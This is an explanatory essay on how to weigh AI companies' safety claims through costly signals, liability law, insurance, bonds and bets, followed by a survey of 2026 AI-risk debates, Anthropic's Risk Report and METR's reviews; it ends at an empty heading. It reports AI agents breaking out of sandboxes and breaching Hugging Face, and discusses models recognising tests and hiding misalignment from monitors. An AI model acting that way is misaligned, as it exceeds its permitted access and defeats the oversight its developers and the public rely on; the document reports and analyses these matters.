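A regulator who can't judge a company's safety evidence can still ask what the company stands to lose if it is wrong. The more the company stands to lose, the less risk of harm it will accept when deciding whether to go ahead. A larger potential loss can also make the company's reassurance more informative, because a company that privately expected harm might refuse to risk the money.

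Economists call such an action a *costly signal*. Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973 to explain why employers might value a degree that taught nothing useful, if less able people found it harder to get one. A long car warranty can work the same way, because the maker of an unreliable car would have to pay for many repairs.

The sum a company puts at stake has to be the right size. Suppose a company gains $10 million if the public believes its reassurance, but must promise to pay a fixed sum if its product causes a disaster. A confident company privately puts the chance of disaster at 0.1%, and one with doubts puts it at 10%.

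| Payment after a disaster | Expected cost to the confident company | Expected cost to the doubtful company | Who would promise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50,000 | $5 million | Both |
| $1 billion | $1 million | $100 million | Only the confident company |
| $20 billion | $20 million | $2 billion | Neither |

The promise separates the two companies only if

gain ÷ doubtful company's probability < payment < gain ÷ confident company's probability

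which here means a payment between $100 million and $10 billion.

Even then, the listener learns only what the company believes, which may be wrong. Robert Kehoe apparently believed his own reassurances about leaded petrol, and might well have staked his own money on them.

### Displays that cost little

In May 1990, during Britain's epidemic of BSE, or "mad cow disease", the agriculture minister John Gummer offered his four-year-old daughter a burger in front of the cameras to show that beef was safe. In 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably spread to people. The human form has since killed 178 people in the United Kingdom.

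With 178 deaths among about 57 million people, the risk from all the beef they had eaten over several years was roughly one in 320,000. The risk from a single burger was a tiny fraction of that. A minister who somehow knew the eventual death toll could still have offered a child the burger, so the display was almost no evidence about the danger to the country, much like Midgley's with leaded petrol. The official inquiry concluded in 2000 that the government had sincerely believed the risk to people was remote.

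Signing a commitment can also put little at stake. In September 2026, AI executives at the White House signed a commitment to certain safety values that President Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). An executive with serious private doubts could have signed it as readily as a confident one.

### Companies too poor to pay

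Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, puts money at stake whether or not a company volunteers it. A listener can learn something from a company's decision to keep selling a product when the company would have to pay for the harm. Lawsuits can also expose internal documents, as they did with tobacco and asbestos, though usually long after the public needed them.

The legal economist Steven Shavell described a basic weakness of tort law in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), which is that a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $1 billion causes $100 billion of harm, it loses at most $1 billion, and its victims bear the rest.

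Suppose this company would gain $100 million from a project. If it had to pay for all the harm, its threshold probability would be about 0.1%. Because it can lose only $1 billion, its threshold is about 9%.

The company also has too little reason to take care. If the chance of the disaster is 1% and a $50 million precaution would halve it, the precaution prevents $500 million of expected harm. But it reduces the company's own expected loss by only $5 million, so a company that considered only its finances wouldn't buy it.

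This has happened with asbestos. Johns-Manville, once the largest American manufacturer of asbestos products, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of lawsuits. Since 1995 the trust that compensates its victims has paid them 10% or less of the value it assigns to their claims.

Some AI developers are much richer than the company in the example. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, could probably pay for a $100 billion disaster. A start-up that released an equally capable model could not, so the same law would give it much less reason to be careful.

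### What insurers know

Shavell suggests, among other remedies, making companies hold a minimum amount of assets or buy liability insurance. With compulsory insurance, somebody other than the company has to put a price on the risk. If an insurer charges $20 million a year for $1 billion of cover, it presumably thinks the chance of a full claim is below 2% a year, since the premium must also pay for its costs and profit.

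Insurers are useful third parties because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, and lose customers to rivals if they overestimate it. But they cap what they will pay, and an insurer that has promised at most $1 billion has no financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $2 billion or $200 billion.

People often cite asbestos as a case in which insurers knew of the danger first, saying that North American insurers were refusing asbestos workers by 1918. The claim usually goes back to Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the insurer Prudential, who wrote in a US government bulletin that year that American and Canadian life insurers generally declined these workers because of the industry's assumed health dangers. Hoffman didn't say how many insurers did this or what evidence they had. Lemen and Landrigan place the refusals shortly after 1918.

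The refusals were still a useful warning, because the insurers were giving up business. But they concerned life insurance for workers, and other insurers went on selling liability cover to asbestos manufacturers for decades. The claims helped bring the Lloyd's of London insurance market close to collapse in the early 1990s. Insurers that had already sold this cover had a reason to keep quiet about the danger, and Lilienfeld found that many of them helped suppress the evidence on cancer.

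Insurers have recently been backing away from covering AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that point. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) proposes four government measures to build a stronger insurance market, and sees insurance as a way to speed up the use of AI.

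Insurers may think only that they can't price the risk from AI, not that AI is very dangerous. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses for $1 million each, and each has an independent 5% chance of a loss. The insurer can expect about 500 claims, rarely many more or fewer, so it can charge each customer a little over $50,000 and make a steady profit.

Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same AI model, and there is a 0.1% chance that it fails everywhere at once. Each business's risk is fifty times smaller, and the expected loss is only $1,000 per business. But the insurer might have to pay out $10 billion in a single week, and may refuse to cover them for that reason alone. It may also refuse because there are too few past claims to tell whether the chance is 0.1% or 3%.

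American insurers similarly stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, until the government agreed to share the losses. They hadn't shown that another huge attack was likely. The AI exclusions are therefore weak evidence that the risk is high, and better evidence that insurers don't find AI companies' reassurances precise enough to use in setting premiums. The exclusions also mostly concern everyday business policies, so they provide very little evidence about extinction.

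### Bonds and bets

A company pays an *assurance bond* before anything goes wrong. Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed in 1990 that anyone starting an environmentally risky project should deposit enough to cover the largest damage that current evidence suggests it could cause. The company would get the money back, with part of the interest, as it showed that the damage hadn't happened or would be smaller than feared. If damage did occur, the bond would pay for it.

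This deals with the judgment-proof problem because the money is already there, and it rewards the company for research that could lower the estimate. It also puts the burden of proof on the company.

Tying up money is expensive even for a company that is right about the risk. Suppose a $10 billion bond costs a company 4% a year more in financing than it earns in interest, or $400 million. A confident company, which puts the chance of losing the bond at 0.1% a year, expects to lose another $10 million a year. A doubtful company, which puts the chance at 10%, expects to lose another $1 billion. If the project earns $600 million a year before these costs, only the confident company will post the bond. If it earns $300 million, both will refuse, so a refusal would not show that a company privately doubts its own reassurance.

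Governments also tend to weaken bonds when companies complain about the cost. American law requires coal companies to guarantee that they will restore the land they mine, but some states let large companies simply promise to pay. Several of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016.

A public bet is easier to arrange. Someone who says there is less than a 1% chance that AI will cause a $1 billion cyberattack next year should be glad to risk $50 to win $1. If they refuse these odds however small the stake, they may not quite believe the 1% figure, or they may just dislike gambling. Accepting is weaker evidence of belief if the person's career depends on sounding optimistic, because the benefit to their career could outweigh a $50 loss.

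Bets about extinction are harder, because someone who bets on it can't collect if they win. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, partly solved this by having Caplan pay up front. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by the start of 2030.

This bet puts only the warner's money at stake, because if the world ends, Caplan loses a repayment he couldn't have spent. Doubling the money in 13 years also amounts to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. That is a decent return for a lender and a lower rate than many credit cards charge a borrower, so two people could sensibly agree to the bet without disagreeing about AI.

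### Charging for the risk before the disaster

After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue, pay or receive compensation. To address this problem, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts act when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been an uninsurable catastrophe. They would charge the developer for the larger risk it took by adding *punitive damages*, which go beyond compensation.

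In a hypothetical example, each AI system of a certain kind has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing extinction. If 8 billion lives are valued at $10 million each, the expected harm is $8 billion per system. If one system in five causes a smaller accident that reveals the danger, courts would have to award $40 billion in damages for each accident for developers to expect to pay the full $8 billion per system. A developer that foresaw those damages would have a reason to make the system safer or not to build it.

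The proposal makes developers pay for risks that ordinary compensation leaves out. But the court would have to estimate the chance of extinction, which is what people disagree about. A $40 billion penalty would bankrupt many companies, so Weil would also require insurance. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, which would rule out such an award after most smaller accidents. And if the first serious accident is the catastrophe itself, the developer would pay nothing.

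### The liability dispute of 2026

On 15 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the government shouldn't give AI companies a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). Three days earlier, however, Dario Amodei had requested a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law, not a liability exemption, so that rival companies could discuss safety together. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company didn't think it needed one (Wright, 2026, *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*).

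Bessent would have had a better case if he had pointed to Illinois, where OpenAI supported a bill earlier in the year, SB 3444, that would have protected developers from liability when AI killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did more than $1 billion of property damage. Developers would have kept this protection unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

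In May an OpenAI representative told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor" in SB 3444, and that the company had merely been silent about it (Capitol Fax, *It's just a bill*, 2026). OpenAI also endorsed SB 315, the stricter bill that later became law. Still, the safe harbor was the most controversial part of SB 3444, and OpenAI could easily have objected to it when the company first testified in favour of the bill.

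In an interview quoted in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026), Bessent also objected that AI companies were warning of a 10% chance of destroying the world while asking for a "liability shield". But a shield against lawsuits is worthless to a company after extinction and valuable only after disasters that leave survivors and courts, like those in the Illinois bill.

The administration says existing liability law will keep companies careful. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found legal experts doubtful. Few precedents show how careful a developer must be, or whether the developer or the user pays when an AI agent causes damage. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to provide when an agent acts by itself. Weil warned that if an agent did something that would be a crime for a person, existing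 law might leave nobody liable. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, repeats this remark from the same reporting.

An advocacy group's lawsuit against OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face breach may clarify a little of this. OpenAI calls the breach a serious incident but says the suit is "completely without merit". According to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, the group wants a court order against further unauthorised access and isn't asking for damages. The case therefore puts little of OpenAI's money at stake.

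Members of Congress have proposed several standards for when a developer would have to pay:

| Proposal | The developer pays if |
|---|---|
| Senator Josh Hawley's outline, September | It designed the system recklessly |
| Bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy | It failed to put reasonable limits on its model's hacking abilities |
| Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act | Its model caused the harm, even if it took reasonable care |

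Suppose a developer has taken every reasonable precaution, and a 0.5% chance of a $10 billion disaster remains. The expected harm is $50 million, and under either of Hawley's standards other people would bear it. Only Trahan's strict liability would make the developer bear it, so that releasing the model would be a sign of what the developer thinks about the remaining risk. Roll Call reports that Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified at Hawley's hearing on 30 September, also recommended strict liability, although he thought existing law was flexible enough to cover some cases.

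Strict liability can also discourage useful products, because a developer pays for the harm its products cause but collects only part of the benefit. Congress has not yet chosen a standard. Democrats are preparing their own liability proposals for January, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

### Does asking for a cap show private doubt?

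The American nuclear industry asked for a limit on its liability in the 1950s, while telling the public that a serious accident was extremely unlikely. Reactor manufacturers told Congress that they couldn't stake their whole companies on one line of business. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped liability at $560 million per accident, of which the government would pay up to $500 million. A government study that year had estimated that the worst accident could do $7 billion of property damage, more than twelve times the cap.

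Critics have argued ever since that the industry can't have believed its own reassurances. If a company sincerely believed the chance of that accident was one in 100,000 a year, its expected cost without a cap would be at most $70,000 a year, which it could easily afford. So the demand for a cap suggests that the companies weren't willing to rely completely on their estimates.

A company that asks for a cap on its liability may still believe an accident is very unlikely. It may want to avoid any risk of bankruptcy, just as a homeowner who doesn't expect a fire buys insurance. Its lenders may insist on a cap, and the company would welcome the subsidy a cap provides in any case. Suppose that 95% of companies with dangerous products would ask for a cap, and so would 80% of companies with safe ones. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so a listener who started with a 5% probability of danger should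 move to only 5.9%. A company that turned down a cap would be much more informative. Only 5% of companies with dangerous products would do so, compared with 20% of those with safe ones, so the ratio would be 0.25 and the probability of danger would fall from 5% to 1.3%.

Unlimited liability may not achieve much either. The owner of Japan's Fukushima plant had no cap on its liability, but the possibility of ruin didn't lead it to build a high enough sea wall. Compensation has come to more than 10 trillion yen, far more than the company could pay alone, and the government had to rescue it.

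The Illinois bill is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI privately thought about its models. It also offered the public less than the nuclear liability cap now does. American reactor operators must buy private insurance and, after a major accident, contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide about $16 billion, and victims of a serious release of radiation generally don't have to prove negligence. SB 3444 called for developers to publish a safety plan but included no means of enforcing it, and victims of a disaster would have had to prove recklessness or intent to get anything from the developer.

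## AI risk in 2026: who calls it small, who calls it large, and what they stand to gain

Most people learn about AI risk more from interviews and posts by people who know the technology than from liability bills. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Marcus (2026) soon called Coxon "the media darling of the moment" in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Less than two weeks after Coxon's post, the head of the world's most valuable company said on television that there was no chance of the world ending by 2030.

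### What the sceptics said

Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, makes the chips that run most advanced AI, put the chance at exactly 0%, according to *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026). His claim covers one outcome and one date. In the same interview, he called concerns about AI safety legitimate and said companies should put engineering resources into safety and verification, so it would be wrong to quote him as saying that AI carries no risk.

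Huang gave some of his reasons on a podcast a few days later. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had recently estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes societal collapse. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, quotes Huang's reply that this figure is "not grounded on science" and that the doomsayers' track record is "horrible". Hinton partly agrees and has called such estimates a "wild guess". But the same lack of evidence counts against an estimate of 0%. Hinton's estimate, as Scribner reports it, also has no deadline, so both men could be roughly right.

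Others could check the track record by listing dated predictions from named people and counting how many came true. The list should include smaller events, such as AI systems breaking out of test environments, as well as extinction. Huang himself has an obvious stake, since a slowdown in AI development would reduce Nvidia's sales.

Andrew Feldman runs Cerebras, another maker of AI chips, which sells to OpenAI. He joked at a conference in October that some AI leaders perhaps shouldn't be allowed to speak in public, as Dmytro Syzov (2026) reported on a Ukrainian news site. Feldman wants them to talk more about the benefits, such as grandchildren who never meet anyone who dies of cancer. He gave no estimate of the danger, and Mullick (2026), in *Cerebras CEO pushes back on AI doomsday fears*, quotes him as saying "We have to regulate it reasonably." He mostly complains that the warnings hurt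 the industry, which they could do even if they were true.

One of Feldman's claims would be easy to test. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘Shouldn’t be allowed to talk in public’* that in December Feldman blamed talk of doom for turning small towns against data centres. In October he had admitted that the industry hadn't been "super good" at working with local communities. A survey of residents could show which of the two mattered more to them.

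Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He used the words "zero concerns" about recent incidents in which AI agents had got out of control, including the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, though the headline applies them to extinction. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, distinguishes the two remarks.

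LeCun says those incidents were "totally preventable". He blames badly designed *sandboxes*, the closed environments that were supposed to contain the agents, and thinks many AI labs lack a basic understanding of security. He also says the agents only did what people had asked them to do, which investigators with access to the logs could check. But if many labs do lack a basic understanding of security, we should expect more incidents, even if each one could be prevented.

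LeCun gave broader reasons in Seoul on 12 October, according to the Korean news site iNews24. He said that today's AI isn't clever enough to control humanity, and that an AI with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear because progress is gradual. He added that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. Even if the first reason is true of today's systems, it could be false of those in five years. The comparison with jets assumes that labs will adopt proper standards, and LeCun thinks many of them handle security badly.

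Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun considers large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, a dead end. LeCun chairs a startup, AMI Labs, that is building a different kind of AI and would gain if investors agreed with him. But he was dismissing fears of an AI takeover long before he founded it, for example in a 2019 article called "Don't Fear the Terminator", though he worked for Facebook at the time.

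David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, said in an interview that the fear of AI "is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas (2026), *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Messages or payments could support that charge, but proving it would not show how dangerous AI is. Sacks has told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own without asking for anything in return, and he prefers product liability to government approval (Constantin (2026), *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He may gain from lighter regulation as an investor, and he also has a policy to defend as Trump's adviser.

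Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised AI companies for years, sells no AI chips or models. He rejects the idea that AI will kill everyone by 2030, but he says it is already doing harm, accuses the leading companies of hubris, and expects machines to become superintelligent eventually. His main objection is that he has never seen a convincing explanation of how a hostile superintelligence would go from wanting to kill people to killing everyone. Readers can check this against the best-known attempt, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Those who find the book persuasive can answer that a chess beginner can't explain how a grandmaster will win, but should still expect to lose.

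Marcus has a reputation as a sceptic to protect. But he already tells his readers that AI companies are dangerous, so he would lose little by warning of extinction too. That makes his doubts better evidence than Huang's, at least about the next few years.

### What the people who warn may gain or lose

| Who | What they say | What they may gain | What it may cost them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI | AI developers should slow down | Investors' attention, influence over new laws | Stricter rules, frightened customers |
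| Researchers who quit, such as Coxon | Their old employers are taking a reckless risk | Fame, a new career | Shares that may be worth millions |
| Hinton and Bengio | AI could destroy humanity | Attention, support for safety research | Pride in their life's work |
| Paid campaigners | Governments must act | Salaries, donations, book sales | Better-paid jobs in industry |

Researchers who were willing to give up money have given the strongest evidence that they are sincere. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take the shares of people who refused, but Kokotajlo didn't know that when he decided, so his refusal is still good evidence of what he believed.

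People can be sincere about AI risk and still be wrong. Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Paul Christiano, who left the same company in 2021 to found a safety nonprofit, has given a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. Both gave up well-paid jobs, yet at least one of their estimates must be well off. We also hear mainly from those who leave in alarm, since a researcher who quit because the fears seemed silly would hardly make the news.

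Campaign groups that exist to prevent a catastrophe would find it hard to announce that the danger has passed. Marcus thinks people who warn of doom have raised close to a billion dollars, or perhaps more. He doesn't explain the figure, but readers could check it against published grants. The money gives campaigners a reason to overstate the danger, though some of them could earn much more at the companies they criticise.

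### Hype, distraction and regulatory capture

Critics suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to advertise how powerful their products are, to distract people from everyday harms such as plagiarism, or to achieve *regulatory capture*, which here means rules that burden competitors more than the companies themselves.

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, the media scholar Serazio (2026) argues that warnings about AI's dangers help to sell it, whether or not anyone intends them to. He reasons that a technology powerful enough to end civilisation should also be able to handle routine work such as email. He notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to sell shares to the public, perhaps at a value of a trillion dollars, but allows that the risks may be real.

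Scott Alexander calls all three theories "clearly false". He argues that experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried, that the executives were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be incredibly dumb. He has an interest of his own, having written a well-known AI forecast, *AI 2027*, with Kokotajlo and others.

Amodei's best evidence is his record from before the companies existed. In 2013, when he wasn't working in technology, he took part in a 62-page debate about the risk from superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told a podcast that he hoped AI developers could learn to cooperate on safety. He also hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of labs to prevent an arms race, much like the joint slowdown Amodei called for nine years later. Altman's record is more mixed. In early 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote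 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He later argued that regulation would hinder AI companies, then returned to warnings in 2026.

Amodei already had his fears in 2013, and his company was founded in 2021, so he is very unlikely to have invented them to sell shares. By the same test, LeCun didn't invent his confidence to help AMI Labs. But this evidence is only about motives, and a sincere warning can still be good advertising, so it doesn't refute Serazio's version of the hype charge.

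Marcus thinks warnings of extinction are good advertising for AI, and says investors put in billions more every time somebody announces that AI will kill us all. LeCun calls such warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Huang's behaviour slightly supports LeCun, since he profits from AI as much as anyone and tries to calm people down. Investment has also grown in months when nobody was talking about extinction. Someone could check whether orders rose or fell after the warnings of September 2026, but so much else happened that month that the answer might not be clear.

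The distraction theory fits recent events poorly. Within weeks of Coxon's post, senators held a hearing about who should pay when AI agents break into computers. In that case, talk of extinction doesn't seem to have drawn attention away from nearer dangers, and may have drawn more attention to them.

Capture is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't require anyone to be insincere. Suppose a new safety rule costs each developer $50 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.25% of its revenue to comply, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would have to close. The large company's executives could support the rule out of real fear, and their company would still gain from it. When Anthropic objected to open Chinese models, which anyone can download and build on, Sacks said the company "doesn't want to have the competition" (ChinaTechNews, *David Sacks Warns Anthropic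 Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). Some people who favor regulation share the worry. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks President Trump is a fool to say that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

Readers can check a proposal for regulatory capture without guessing at motives. They can ask whether it exempts small developers and whether it would bind the company proposing it. Amodei's plan does fairly well on the second question, because it would let a government agency block Anthropic's own training.

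### Does a warning cost an executive anything?

Some of the warnings from AI executives go against their interests much more clearly than others.

General warnings about AI may even attract investors, and a company that calls for everyone to slow down gives up nothing until the others agree. Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Amodei may still be sincere, since someone who expects rivals to carry on regardless can want everyone to stop and still keep going. But an executive with no fears at all could have made the same call, because it required no immediate sacrifice.

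Admissions about a company's own products and mistakes are much harder to explain as advertising. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". In the same document, it disclosed a serious lapse, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For eleven months, contractors had used models without the filters meant to stop the models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. That disclosure would appeal to few investors. A company preparing to sell shares does have legal reasons to disclose its problems, so the admission is less generous than it might seem, but it is still just as believable.

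### Comparing groups with different stakes

If interests explained most of what people say about AI risk, groups with different interests should give very different answers. Alexander relies on a 2024 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics without a company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

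These figures make it hard to argue that only people who sell AI are worried, but the answers depend a good deal on the question. In the survey's previous round, in 2023, 38% to 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. People who think about the danger a lot may also have been more willing to reply.

Forecasters with no stake in AI have been much less worried than AI experts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included *superforecasters*, people with excellent records at predicting world events. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the AI experts who took part. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

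The superforecasters should get a lot of weight if track records are the best guide to experts, but they earned theirs on questions that resolve within a year or two. They also underestimated AI, giving only a 2.3% chance that it would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. The AI experts gave 8.6%, which was also too low. These errors don't show that either group is wrong about extinction, because AI could become very capable without killing anyone.

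The public is more pessimistic than experts about AI in general. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. This matches the earlier comparison between AI researchers and the British public, but the experts also know more about AI, and the question wasn't about extinction.

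Most of the evidence about what company staff think is testimony. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon's account and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also said the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Marcus thinks the fear is misplaced but accepts that many people at these companies feel it. Nobody can tell from a few posts how many other staff agree.

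A proper survey of staff would still be hard to interpret, because people choose where to work. Some who expect a catastrophe avoid the industry, while people who expect AI to become extremely powerful are drawn to it. Suppose that of 1,000 AI researchers, 200 expect AI to be powerful and dangerous, 300 expect it to be powerful and safe, and 500 expect neither. If a fifth of the first group, two fifths of the second and a tenth of the third join the leading companies, we get this:

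| Researchers' view | At the companies | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful and dangerous | 40 (19%) | 160 (20%) |
| Powerful and safe | 120 (57%) | 180 (23%) |
| Neither | 50 (24%) | 450 (57%) |

The share of worried people is almost the same in both places, although the two groups of researchers think very differently and nobody has changed their mind. So Alexander may be right that company staff are no more likely than outsiders to raise the alarm, but this can't show that working at a company has no effect on people's views.

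### Anthropic's case that the risk is low

A formal risk report gives readers more to examine than an interview does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides the argument about misalignment into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

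Four lines of evidence support the "very unlikely": Anthropic's experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately used adversarial training, the way it trained the new models, and its tests of them. Anthropic says each alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a stronger conclusion if they are independent. If, for illustration, a reader starts at even odds and each line cuts the odds of misalignment to a third of what they were, four independent lines bring the probability down to about 1%. If all four had the same weakness and so amounted to one piece of evidence, the probability would be 25%.

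Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. If so, good behaviour in tests would be less reassuring for earlier models as well as new ones. The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Claude could catch a gap in the reasoning, but a misaligned model might also approve the report, so Claude's approval is very weak evidence that it is aligned.

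METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, examined this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, leaned towards agreeing that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

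An argument from limited capability gets weaker as models improve. METR's staff estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI itself. If the estimate is right, six months of progress now weakens the argument about as much as a year did in that earlier period.

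In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version of the report. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. "Not yet 2" and "roughly 2" both describe that figure accurately, but Anthropic chose the more reassuring description. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

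### How independent is the reviewer?

METR could see the private report only because Anthropic let it, and the terms differed from one review to the next.

| METR's subject | What METR could see | What Anthropic could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment (October) | The internal risk report only | Anything, including the whole review; it removed nothing |
| Risks from automated research (November) | The private report and other internal data | Any information that wasn't already public |
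| Speed of progress (November) | Internal data and about 15 interviews, over eleven weeks | The same; it removed most of the key evidence |

The October terms resemble those under which the Bureau of Mines studied leaded petrol, except that METR told its readers about the veto. According to a Japanese news report by Kanehiro Akinai (2026), Anthropic had meanwhile begun giving six METR staff almost the same access as its own risk team, and it has no veto over what they publish about risk. Anthropic can still make redactions, and METR can disclose when it does.

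Anthropic made heavy use of its right to redact in the assessment of its speed. METR could state its conclusions freely, but couldn't publish most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since competitors could use evidence about how a company speeds up its research. The published conclusion was also less comfortable for Anthropic than its own August statement, so the company doesn't seem to have used the redactions to hide bad news. But readers can't check the estimate, so they have to decide how far to trust METR.

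SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, doesn't trust METR as a check. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and ties that would disqualify a financial auditor. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. It says it took no payment for the November assessment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The experiments with auditors and negotiators suggest that friendly relations can bias people even when they have nothing to gain financially.

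METR's record of disagreement counts in its favour, because a reviewer who wanted only to please Anthropic would not have written such critical reviews. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February edition, concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. METR's reviews in October and November criticised the company again, but both times METR still accepted that the risk was low. Nobody has yet seen whether METR would publicly call a model too dangerous to use, or what would happen to its access if it did.

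METR's agreement that the risk is low can be useful even if METR is poor at detecting danger. Suppose it would agree in 95% of cases where the risk is low, and in 40% of cases where it is high, because it misses the problem or hesitates to report it. On hearing METR agree, a listener who started with a 10% probability of high risk would drop to about 4.5%. If METR instead agreed in 80% of high-risk cases, the listener would drop only to about 8.6%. Both figures would fall further if a government gave evaluators a legal right of access, because a company couldn't then punish an unwelcome finding by shutting them out.

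### One dismissal and one warning

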